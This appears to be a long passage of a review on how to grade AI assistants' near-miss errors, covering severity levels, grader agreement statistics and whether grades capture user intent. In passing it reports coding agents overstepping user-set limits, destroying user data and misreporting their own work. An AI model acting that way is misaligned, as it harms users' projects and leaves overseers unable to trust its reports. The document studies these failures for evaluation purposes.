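| Botched a command | 3% | Used syntax that the developer's system did not accept |

The most common cause, at 36%, was the agent not following a clear instruction. Gaps or ambiguities in the developer's request accounted for 15%, and the agent acting before it had looked at enough of the project accounted for 11%. Less often, the agent expanded the task, lost track of something said earlier, or followed its usual habits instead of the developer's stated preference.

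The infinite scrolling was a plausible response to a vague request, since it lets a user see more content and the developer had asked only "could we paginate?" Tang and colleagues describe misread intent in general as a plausible response to a vague request, but they trace only 44% of misreadings to an underspecified request. The labeling instructions also defined a misreading as a case where the request "left interpretive room", so some of the apparent plausibility comes from the definition.

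For severity, the model assigned each episode to one of five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | No harm, and the developer did not act on the error | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust only | The developer wasted attention, but the error did not change the project | 90.50% |
| Easily reversed damage | The agent changed something, but a quick fix could undo it | 8.44% |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | Repair would need substantial reconstruction, or the change was effectively permanent | 0.07% |
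| Unobservable | The log did not show the outcome | 0.91% |

Damage outside the project was more likely to be hard to undo. Five of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed ones. In one case, a developer asked an agent to let users log in without a password. According to the developer, the agent's changes to the cloud setup destroyed existing user data, and a later change would have deleted the user database again. The request was ordinary, and the developer presumably thought it too obvious to say that existing users' data should be kept.

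The line between wasted effort and easily reversed damage is less clear. The slide episode counts as easily reversed damage because the agent edited the document. The infinite scrolling episode counts only as wasted effort, even though the agent appears to have built the feature into the developer's site. By the written definitions, both episodes probably belong at the same level.

### Testing the 90.5% figure

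The share of episodes that cost only effort or trust is the most reassuring number in the study, and two human annotators provide a way to test it. They independently labeled 100 randomly chosen episodes and agreed on severity 71% of the time. Suppose that each had used the five levels in the reported proportions but assigned them at random. The probability that both would choose a given level is the square of its share, so their expected agreement would be:

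0.9050² + 0.0844² + 0.0091² + 0.0008² + 0.0007² ≈ 0.83

On this assumption, chance alone would produce 82.6% agreement. The annotators agreed only 71% of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be (0.71 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = −0.67.

That value is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong. If each annotator had put 90.5% of the episodes in "effort or trust only", each would have put 9.5% somewhere else. Even if those exceptions never overlapped, they would cover only 19% of the episodes, and the annotators would have agreed on the other 81%. They agreed on only 71%, so the two annotators' shares for that label must average 85.5% or less.

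The annotators then discussed their differences and settled on a single set of labels. The model's severity labels matched this set only 64% of the time, its lowest accuracy on any of the six things it labeled. If the experts' labels had followed the reported proportions, a judge that always answered "effort or trust only" would have scored about 90%. If the model chose that label for 90.5% of the sample, the experts can have chosen it for at most 73.5%, because a higher share would have pushed the match rate above 64%.

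With only 100 episodes in the sample, the 95% range for the model's accuracy is wide, from 54% to 73%, and the mix of episodes may have been unusual. But even if the accuracy were 73%, the experts' share would be at most 82.5%.

Tang and colleagues' reason for avoiding kappa doesn't help here, because it applies when annotators nearly always agree, and these did not.

The calculation does not show that the errors did more damage than reported, because the experts may have moved episodes to "none" or "unobservable", which would not add any damage. When the researchers ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 sessions, its severity labels differed from GPT-5.4's mainly over whether an episode was wasted effort or easily reversed damage. The experts may also have had difficulty making that distinction for unwanted edits like the infinite scrolling. It still seems likely that most episodes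 did no lasting harm, but the 90.5% figure is much less certain than it looks.

The figure of 0.07% for damage that is hard to reverse has even less support. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would most likely contain no such episode, so the experts' labels cannot confirm it. The reported share stayed below 2% with the second model, but a rate just under 2% would mean about 300 episodes rather than 11. The logs also end with the session, so they would miss any damage discovered later.

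### Five cues for harm

Taken together, these studies suggest five things that graders should consider when they decide whether a near miss is harmful.

The first cue is whether the error changes the meaning of the output for someone who relies on it. MQM, the translation scheme, uses this to separate major errors from minor ones. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 57 employees of one company, who assessed AI answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. They liked rewrites that kept the core meaning and removed only what was harmful, but some preferred the original, flaws included, when the rewrite no longer addressed the question. This cue has limits, because every error in the caption experiments changed the meaning and people still rated some much worse than others.

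Reversibility matters too, but graders can't rely on it alone. The assistant can't unsend the note that begins "Hi Dayna", so a strict reading of Tang and colleagues' levels would class output A as permanent damage. Output D would be the milder error because the user could restore the calendar within a minute. Graders therefore need to ask what the user would want to undo, and whether undoing it would also reverse its effects on other people.

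Obvious errors tend to get harsh ratings. Candello and colleagues' participants thought that answers with typos or punctuation mistakes were less credible and less competent. But users are also more likely to catch obvious errors before they do any harm. A wrong time in a neatly written note is more dangerous than a misspelled name because nothing about it looks wrong. This makes the episodes in which agents misreported their own work particularly concerning, since a developer who believes a task is finished may stop checking it. Checking can also take a long time. In GDPval, an expert's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average.

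Crossing a limit the user set deserves attention even when little goes wrong. Most of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes involved this, though 11 cases are too few to show how often it leads to damage. It also matters because a user who restricts an assistant may know about a danger that neither the assistant nor the grader can see.

Finally, how much harm an error does depends on what the output is for. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a lawyer drafting a contract, who needs precision, with a worker brainstorming, who may want creative ideas even if they are inaccurate. A wrong date that does no harm in the brainstorm could ruin the contract. GDPval's definition of "catastrophic" likewise refers to the consequences of using the work in real life.

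### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these findings to sort near misses into three grades: harmless, inconvenient (someone has to make an effort or accept a small loss) and harmful. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and the studies do not establish how much weight each cue should get.

1. **Meaning and permission.** Would anyone who relies on the output believe or do something that the user did not want? Did the assistant do anything that the user had ruled out or not authorized? If the answer to both is no, the error is harmless and the grader can stop. Otherwise it is at least costly.
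2. **Visibility.** Would the user, or someone else who could put it right, notice the error before it takes effect? The grader should imagine a person who does not already know that it is there. If nobody would notice in time, go to step 4.
3. **Reversibility.** Could that person undo the error quickly and completely, including anything that others have done in response? If so, the error is costly and the grader can stop.
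4. **Stakes.** What would the user or anyone else lose if the error stood? If the loss is serious, the error is harmful. If not, it is costly.

The questions about meaning and permission come first so that a harmless but permanent mistake, like the misspelled name, never reaches the question about reversibility. The permission question can raise the grade to "costly" but not to "harmful", so an assistant that adds an unrequested reminder to the calendar doesn't get the same grade as one that deletes a colleague's meeting. A grader who works for a bank or a hospital might reasonably want a stricter rule.

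The table applies the procedure to the four outputs, assuming the user checks the calendar the same day and has to agree on a budget with Dana by the end of the week.

| Output | Deciding step | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Hi Dayna" | 1: Dana still learns the right time | Harmless | The wrong name puts off an important new client |
| B. Friday, 11:30 a.m. | 3: the user can pick a new time and tell Dana | Costly | Nobody notices until Friday afternoon |
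| C. Meeting canceled, call proposed | 3: the user can rebook if Dana is still free | Costly | Dana fills the slot and the budget deadline passes |
| D. All Thursday meetings moved | 4: colleagues may already have changed their plans | Harmful | The user restores the meetings before anyone receives an update |

In Output B, the harm can depend on what the assistant tells the user. If the confirmation reads "Moved to Friday at 11:30 a.m.", the user will probably spot the problem and fix it. If it reads "Done, your meeting is now on Friday afternoon", the user has no reason to check. Dana then waits alone on Friday morning, the user turns up after lunch, and the budget may not get settled. The second error is harmful and the first is only inconvenient, but a grader who sees only the calendar could not tell them apart because the entry is the same in both cases.

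The grades for outputs C and D could both change within hours. The assistant has no control over whether Dana fills her Friday or a colleague cancels a trip, so grading by what happened depends partly on luck. Graders can reduce the role of luck by judging what was likely when the assistant acted. For D, other people had probably planned their week around those meetings, so harm was likely even if everyone turns out to be flexible.

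The steps don't distinguish slips from misreadings, since both can cause the same harm. The cause matters more for predicting later errors, because an assistant that misunderstands "afternoon" is likely to make the same mistake with the next request for an afternoon slot. Tang and colleagues found that errors tended to persist. After a session in which the developer had objected to something, there was a 52% chance of another objection in the next session on the same project, compared with 34% after a session without one. Each of the seven forms of error was also more likely than usual after an error of the same form. Difficult projects or demanding developers may explain some of this, but a grader who finds a harmful misreading has good reason to check the assistant's other bookings.

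## How far do human graders agree?

Human graders usually agree on whether an output is wrong, but much less on what kind of error it contains or exactly where the error is. The apparent size of this gap depends partly on which statistic the researchers chose, and that choice matters a lot for near misses.

### How rare errors affect kappa

Suppose two graders sort 100 outputs into harmless and harmful. They agree that 90 are harmless and 2 are harmful. They disagree on the other 8, and each grader calls 4 of those harmful. They therefore agree on 92% of the outputs, which sounds high.

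Each grader called 94 outputs harmless and 6 harmful, and they agreed on 92% of the outputs. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so Cohen's kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If both graders had called the same 46 outputs harmless and the same 46 harmful, agreement would still have been 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84.

The 92% is how often a second grader would confirm the first one's label. The low kappa reflects how poorly the graders agreed on which outputs were harmful. At least one grader flagged 10 outputs, but both flagged only 2. Sets of near misses often combine high agreement with a low kappa because most of the errors in them do little harm.

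Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise researchers to use statistics that correct for chance instead of percent agreement. Tang and colleagues preferred percent agreement for their coding sessions. Both positions have merit, and a team can satisfy both by publishing the four counts (90, 2, 4 and 4) next to the kappa.

The same problem occurred in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), where AI graders had high percent agreement on one label but low kappas because the labels were so unbalanced. The paper cites a kappa of 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts use 0.80. A fixed minimum is hard to defend when a change in the mix of outputs can move kappa from 0.29 to 0.84.

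### Small and large disagreements

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. On a scale of harmless, costly and harmful, a grader who calls output B (the 11:30 a.m. booking) costly is closer to one who calls it harmful than a grader who calls it harmless. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The most common version counts each disagreement as the square of the number of levels between the two grades, so harmless against costly counts 1 and harmless against harmful counts 4. Suppose two graders each call 50 outputs harmless, 30 costly and 20 harmful, and agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned the same number of each grade at random, the expected disagreement would average 1.22 per output.

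| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Observed disagreement per output | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between neighboring levels | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| All between harmless and harmful | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works for any number of graders, even if some have not graded every output. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

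### Agreement on mathematical proofs

Graders should find it easier to agree on Olympiad proofs, because they have a detailed marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7, with the marking scheme and a correct solution on the screen.

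The experts gave exactly the same score to 58% of the proofs and came within one point on 85%. Their scores differed by more than two points on 6%. Weighted kappa was 0.76. They also graded 50 proofs in which an AI model had planted the errors. On these, their scores matched exactly on only 51% but never differed by more than one point, and weighted kappa was 0.78.

These figures may somewhat overstate how far graders agree, because the researchers designed each error to match a deduction in the marking scheme. A naturally occurring error may not fit any of the listed deductions.

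Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, asked mathematicians to grade AI solutions to research-level problems. Normally the author of a problem grades the solutions to it. To test reliability, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. For overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, they agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. They also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each solution:

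| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did the model understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Did it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Did it invent facts? | 74.4% |
| Did it make a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Did it make a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Did it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Did it use incorrect logic? | 66.7% |

Agreement of 66.7% on a yes-or-no question is weaker than it sounds. If each grader found incorrect logic in half the solutions, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be 0.33. If each found it in 80% of solutions, chance would produce 68% agreement, slightly more than the graders achieved.

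The figure for calculation errors is surprising, because whether a calculation is wrong is hardly a matter of opinion. One of the graders probably overlooked the error or classed it as something else.

### Agreement on kinds of error

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far graders agreed on the correctness and the kind of error of the same answers. The benchmark consists of riddles that native speakers wrote about their own cultures. Two native speakers graded each of 4,018 AI answers from 0 to 3 and assigned it one of 13 types, such as "hallucinated" or "different valid answer".

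Graders agreed on whether the answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80, and on the four-level score with a weighted kappa of 0.80. For the 13 types, kappa was 0.31, or 0.41 with partial credit when graders chose different types within the same score. Agreement on correctness varied between communities, but even the lowest reported kappa, 0.59 for Ukrainian, was higher than either overall figure for types.

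One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for November 9. One model answered "9 November", giving the right date but not its name. The annotator scored this 0 and classed it as the right category but the wrong entity. The guidelines also had a type for partially correct answers at the wrong level of detail, which seems to fit at least as well. A grader who chose that type would have given the answer a 2.

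Beesetty's graders likewise agreed far better on whether an answer was right than on why the model had failed.

This pattern arises partly because thirteen types give graders more ways to differ than two, and the differences between types are often small. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier review of many studies, which found that agreement depends significantly on the number of categories and on how intensively the graders trained. A team that needs reliable grades can therefore use fewer types, but it will learn less about each error.

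### Agreement on translation errors

Graders using MQM must mark the exact location, category and severity of each translation error, which together are almost everything that people find hard to agree on.

In the Google study that adapted MQM, six professional translators graded each language pair. Freitag and colleagues gave them similar amounts of output from every system, so their average scores should have been close. For Chinese–English, the graders' average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 per segment. For fluency errors alone, the highest average was more than three times the lowest. One English–German grader barely used the "awkward style" category, while another used it more than usual. The graders did not all see the same documents, which may explain some of these differences.

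Agreement on single segments is lower still. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) checked how often three professionals' MQM scores agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the translations were tied. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.218 for Chinese–English and 0.235 for English–German.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested people and AI models on data from WMT and on a new set of translations in 70 language pairs. Agreement between people was well below 0.667 for nearly all 70 pairs, and close to zero or negative for English–Hindi and English–Thai. The task was also difficult for the models, which agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on most measures of error location.

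The researchers measured overlap between marked errors with a statistic called F1. If two graders each mark 100 errors and 50 of each grader's marks match the other's, F1 is 0.50. On the WMT data, the figures for pairs of human graders were:

| What the graders had to agree on | F1 |
|---|---|
| Location of an error, with one shared character enough | 0.51 |
| Location of a major error | 0.45 |
| Location of a minor error | 0.33 |
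| That a passage contains no errors | 0.10 |

The last figure means that if each grader called 100 passages error-free, they would have only about 10 in common. Almaghout and colleagues suggest this is because the passages were long and graders disagreed about whether tiny imperfections counted as errors. In the set of 70 language pairs, however, graders agreed more on minor errors (F1 of 0.27) than on major ones (0.20).

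The study also shows that high agreement can mislead. With a simpler scheme, in which graders mark errors and choose an overall score themselves, alpha for English–Egyptian Arabic was above 0.90. But about 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and graders had instructions to score such translations 0. Agreement was high because the error was glaring and the rule was explicit, so we can infer little from it about how well the same graders would agree on a near miss.

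Averages can still be useful when graders often disagree about single outputs, because harsh and lenient judgments partly cancel out. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a study would need 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English to produce nearly the same ranking as their full data, with a rank correlation of 0.9. These averages don't help a user who wants to know how bad one particular booking was.

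### Why graders disagree

Graders can give different grades to the same near miss for at least four reasons. Output B could produce any of them.

| Source of disagreement | Example for output B | How a team can recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | One grader sees "Friday" and does not check the time | The grader accepts the error once someone points it out |
| Vague levels | Both expect the user to rebook, but the scale does not cover rebooking | They describe the same harm and choose different grades |
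| Different severity thresholds | One grader calls any rebooking harmful | The same grader is harsher on most outputs |
| Different readings of intent | One grader thinks any time on Friday would do | They disagree about what a correct output would have been |

Even professional translators often miss errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked translators to review their own earlier marks. The translators added errors equal to 30% of their original total for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German, and deleted only about 10%.

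Vague grade levels matter most for errors that could be slips. Ospanov and colleagues describe a proof with an index that was off by one. The same AI grader labelled the error a transcription slip when it argued for full marks and a critical algebraic error when it argued for 5 out of 7. Human graders can make the same two arguments if the marking scheme doesn't specify how to treat a wrong index.

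In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly separate three causes of disagreement among people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous wording in the policy, and real differences in values. Mistakes call for better training and checks, ambiguity for clearer wording, and differences in values for deliberation. They object to settling every disagreement by majority vote because it ignores the cause. If two of three graders overlook the meeting time, a vote would pass output B.

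The causes of disagreement are sometimes hard to separate, because clarifying a vague level often means deciding whose values it should reflect. For example, a team that counts a lost morning as "costly" has also decided how much the user's morning is worth.

Mistakes can also look like differences of opinion. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, three people used written definitions of several kinds of harm to judge the user's intent in conversations with AI systems. They were not unanimous on 23 of every 1,000 conversations for hate speech and 301 for non-violent crime. The researchers then examined 91 cases in which most of the people had disagreed with most of the AI graders. They found that people had often filed a conversation under only one category, such as financial harm, when others also applied and the task allowed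 several.

Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, so asking graders to explain themselves may not reveal why they disagree. The researchers instead train a simple statistical model on each grader's past labels to identify which features of a text lead that grader to call it unsafe. These models predicted the labels of AI graders with over 80% accuracy. The method needs many labels from each person, so it suits a permanent grading team better than a one-off study.

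### When disagreement is informative

Kraus and Kroll argue that the right response to disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. Their scale starts with facts that anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement about these facts is noise that researchers should remove. The middle of the scale covers patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some real ambiguity. The far end covers judgments that draw on a person's own experience and beliefs, and the spread of answers there is part of the result.

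Grading output B involves all three. Graders can check the calendar to see whether the meeting is at 11:30, and a guideline can define "afternoon". How much a lost morning matters depends on the person who loses it. A team that only averages overall grades cannot tell whether graders disagree because someone misread the calendar or because they have different values.

Forcing agreement on a subjective question can make the grades worse. Kraus and Kroll recount a study that sorted television shows by violence, using rules so strict that the graders agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

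Some evidence suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain why graders disagree, because disagreements cluster on the same items and random lapses of attention would not. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An AI judge matched the most popular label less often when the people were divided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for text classification, where AI models disagreed most with a human coder on texts that had also divided other coders.

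Still, graders can disagree about an item that has a right answer if it is hard to check. When Schmitt and colleagues looked into their graders' disagreements, they found that some second graders had sincerely but wrongly marked a solution incorrect because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck the output, but it is not enough reason to accept both grades.

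Disagreement about what the user wanted is a special case because the user usually knows the answer. If graders split on whether the user would accept a late-morning slot, the team can ask. If it can't, disagreement among several careful readers still means the request was probably ambiguous, and the assistant should perhaps have asked before booking anything.

### Grading outputs side by side

The simplest remedy with measured results is to show graders two outputs for the same request at once. Song and colleagues had the same translators mark errors in single translations and in pairs. In a third version, they saw a pair and only chose the better translation.

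| Method | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.238 | 0.240 |

The gain is respectable for English–German and small for Chinese–English, and agreement stays low in every version.

The effect on each grader's own consistency was much larger. When the same error occurred in two translations of a Chinese text, graders who saw the translations separately marked it in the same place in both only 27% of the time. Graders who saw them side by side did so 68% of the time. For English–German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. This makes comparisons between systems fairer, because one system is less likely to lose points for an error that the grader overlooked in the other. The marks can still be wrong,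 since a grader may wrongly object to the same phrase in both translations.

Consistency also improved by 18 to 20 percentage points for pairs of systems the graders had not seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that practice in comparing translations sharpened the graders' standards, but they also mention anchoring, the tendency to stick with a judgment one has already seen or made.

### Correcting another grader's marks

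Anchoring is a more serious concern when graders see each other's work. Riley and colleagues gave translators a text already marked for errors and let them delete, change or add marks. The translators left 62% of another person's marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 67% for English–German, compared with 81% and 83% of their own. They also marked new errors, equal to more than half of the original total.

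If a second grader revised the first grader's marks, agreement between them would look high whether or not the second grader had thought about those marks. Riley and colleagues avoided this by comparing groups with no members in common. One group was a translator who revised their own marks, and the other was two translators who revised each other's and had not seen the first one's work. The researchers measured overlap character by character and gave half credit when both groups marked the same text but at different severities.

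| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side revised | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| Both sides revised | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.38 to 0.39 |

People cannot copy marks they have never seen, so this increase is probably real. Some of it could come from marking more text, which makes accidental overlap more likely. But the groups also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, rising from about 57% to about 65% for English–German, and accidental overlap would not obviously explain that.

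The researchers tested anchoring directly by planting false errors. In one document per language pair, they marked random words as major errors, using only words that none of three earlier graders had objected to. Translators left 12.8% of these false errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. One English–German translator left 78.8% unchanged.

Most of the translators were therefore checking what they saw, but a few were mostly accepting it. The test may also understate the problem, because a random word labeled as a major error is easier to reject than a colleague's plausible but mistaken objection. A team using this method could occasionally plant a few false errors to find the graders who accept everything.

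### Examples and reconciliation

Grading guides often include anchored examples, sample outputs with the correct grade attached. These ought to help when levels are vague. If the guide includes a late-morning booking graded "costly", for instance, graders know how to grade output B. Most of the measured evidence comes from AI graders, and it is discouraging. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding ten examples to the instructions changed their AI judges' kappa for correctness by about 0.01 or less. Almaghout and colleagues also saw no improvement from examples. People may benefit more, particularly if they first discuss the examples in a practice round, as Kraus and Kroll recommend for training in general, but examples cannot help a grader who doesn't notice the meeting time.

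Reconciliation means that graders discuss their differences and settle on one grade. Ospanov and colleagues used it for their 48 proofs, after the two experts had graded independently. It can fix a missed error in seconds, because one grader only has to point to it. But reconciliation always ends in agreement, so the final grades don't reveal whether the discussion improved them or the more confident grader won. The 58% exact agreement describes the experts' grades before they talked, and the study did not measure how reliable the final grades were. To measure that, a team would need to have two pairs of graders reconcile separately, then compare the pairs' final grades.

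## Do the grades measure what the user intended?

The grader is usually not the user, so graders can all agree and still be wrong about what the user wanted. For example, ten graders might all give an assistant full marks for moving the meeting with Dana to Friday at 3 p.m., unaware that the user picks up a child from school at that time every Friday and didn't think to mention it.

Agreement among graders shows that grades are reliable, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are said to measure. A score called "matches user intent" has construct validity if it rises when outputs match the user's intent better, and doesn't rise merely because they are longer or better written. It has criterion validity if it predicts something that matters outside the grading, such as whether the user keeps the booking. In a pilot program for testing AI applications, NIST (2025),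 the US standards agency, defined validity as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements for the intended use. Applying this definition still requires someone to decide what those requirements were.

### Four stand-ins for intent

Graders cannot observe intent directly, so they rely on a stand-in for it.

| Stand-in | Example for output B (Friday, 11:30 a.m.) | How it can mislead |
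|---|---|---|
| The user's own rating | The user rates the booking 5 out of 5 | The user hasn't noticed that it is in the morning |
| A specification written beforehand | "The meeting must start between noon and 5 p.m." | It leaves out the school run |
| A later repair turn | "No, I meant after lunch" | Most users never send one, and some ask for something new |
| An expert's inference | A professional secretary assumes that the user wants the morning free | The assumption reflects the secretary's other clients |

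Users know best what they wanted, but they may misjudge whether they got it. In its pilot, NIST scored three applications separately on the perceptions of people who tried them and on labels from trained annotators. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a travel planner scored 1.67 from users and 3.06 from annotators. An application that had to discuss TV shows without spoilers scored 5.00 from users and 3.58 from annotators. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores don't show which group was right, but the choice of which group stands in for user intent can raise or lower the result.

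Users also praise responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of conversations with AI models. In one, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and the users were praising it to encourage it to continue.

Every grader can apply the same specification, but its author has to anticipate what will matter, and the request may change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which the user's wishes shift from message to message. Even leading models did much worse after only six shifts. A grader who used a specification written for the first message would be checking the final output against an outdated request.

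A repair turn is a later message in which the user corrects the system or restates what they meant. It can contain information that nobody could infer from the original request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 answers that real users had objected to and asked two AI models to revise them. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the user's objection and in 70% when it didn't. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

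The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision based on the objection had fixed the problem. An AI judge that saw the two revisions but not the objection preferred the fixed one in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These percentages are uncertain because an AI judge also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its agreement with a person on real conversations was low (a kappa of 0.24).

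Most failures never produce a repair turn. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 168,563 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 78% of the 29,640 conversations where the user's goal failed, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of the conversations were a single request and reply, but the share was still 54.7% among longer ones. The most common silent failure, which they call "the drift", was an answer that addressed a different but related goal. In another, "the confidence trap", ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

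A collection of near misses built from repair turns would therefore include the morning booking if the user caught the mistake on Wednesday, but not if they missed the meeting and never returned to the conversation.

An expert can infer the user's intent for every output, including those the user never commented on. But outsiders are often poor at guessing what someone else thinks. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged each of 175 pairs of conversations, choosing the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. Counting ties, they agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. These figures measure how often the annotators agreed with each other, not how often they were right. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) measures accuracy, though for emotions rather than intentions. It compared outsiders' labels of the feelings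 in online posts with the writers' own labels, and kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45.

### When users change their minds

All four stand-ins assume that the user wanted something definite when making the request, but people sometimes find out what they want by seeing what they get. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) uses "criteria drift", a term from earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, for the way users' standards change as they see a model's outputs. A user who asked for Friday afternoon might see 11:30 a.m. in the calendar, realize that this leaves the whole afternoon free, and be delighted. The assistant still made an error in following the request, but the user would now give it full marks.

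The reverse is also common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The conversation looks the same whether the user was vegan all along and forgot to say so or just remembered that a vegan friend is coming to dinner. The recipe missed an unstated constraint in the first case but was a good answer to the request as it stood in the second.

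To screen out such personal corrections, the researchers had an AI model decide whether each correction should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It kept only 47.9%. A human reviewer who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. The filter makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but a grader judging whether an output suited a particular user should keep the personal corrections, since they may be the only record of that user's unstated constraints.

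Graders can at least measure how far their standards have moved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated research ideas in two waves. Both waves included the same control idea, so the researchers could subtract the change in each person's rating of it from that person's later ratings. A team that grades an assistant's work every month could include a few old outputs in each batch to make the same correction.

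### Full marks for outputs that miss part of the intent

A holistic score can hide a missing part of the user's intent. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested this with 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each full prompt covered eight parts of a user's intent: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Peng then made seven shorter versions of each prompt, each omitting a different part but never the "what". Six models answered in Chinese and three in English and Japanese, producing 2,880 outputs.

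An AI judge gave each output a holistic score from 1 to 5 without knowing which part of the prompt was missing, if any. It then scored how well the output matched each part of the full prompt, and Peng combined these marks into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Of the 1,440 Chinese outputs with both scores, 25.7% got a holistic 5 but a fidelity score below 0.8. Among 634 English outputs, the share was 58.6%. One business analysis got full marks but used neither of the two methods the full prompt specified.

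Some of these outputs may have deserved full marks. A model can't write for an audience that nobody specified, so an output can be an excellent response to the words of a prompt and still miss the user's intent. Such an output doesn't help a user who needs it written for the right audience, but the grader should not mark the model down for that.

The fidelity score has a validity problem of its own. If it measures how much of the intent an output preserves, it should fall when the prompt leaves part of the intent out. Peng's statistical test found the expected fall in only 17% of comparisons for Chinese, 22% for Japanese and none for English. The size of the changes is also telling. In 31.5% of cases, which Peng classed as ones where the model could make up for the missing part, fidelity rose by an average of 0.118. In the other 68.5%, it fell by an average of 0.061. The overall change was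 therefore

0.315 × 0.118 − 0.685 × 0.061 ≈ −0.005

On average, deleting part of the intent made almost no difference to the score. Many of the low scores probably had another cause, such as models ignoring details still in the prompt, or a judge that graded harshly.

Peng also asked two research collaborators to rate 60 of the outputs, including 25 with full holistic marks and low fidelity. The collaborators gave these 25 an average of 3.12, while the judge gave them 5. However, they gave an average of only 3.90 to outputs that the judge had scored highly on both measures, so roughly 1.1 points of the 1.88-point gap came from stricter marking in general. The missing intent might explain the remaining 0.8 or so.

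The two raters' holistic scores agreed with a kappa of 0.006, which is no better than chance. One rater gave the same average, 3.60, to outputs from full prompts and to outputs that the judge had considered poor. The raters' fidelity scores had a rank correlation of 0.478, and Peng concludes that scoring the parts separately is more stable. That comparison favors the fidelity scores, because ordinary kappa counts only identical grades as agreement, while a rank correlation requires only that the raters rank the outputs in a similar order.

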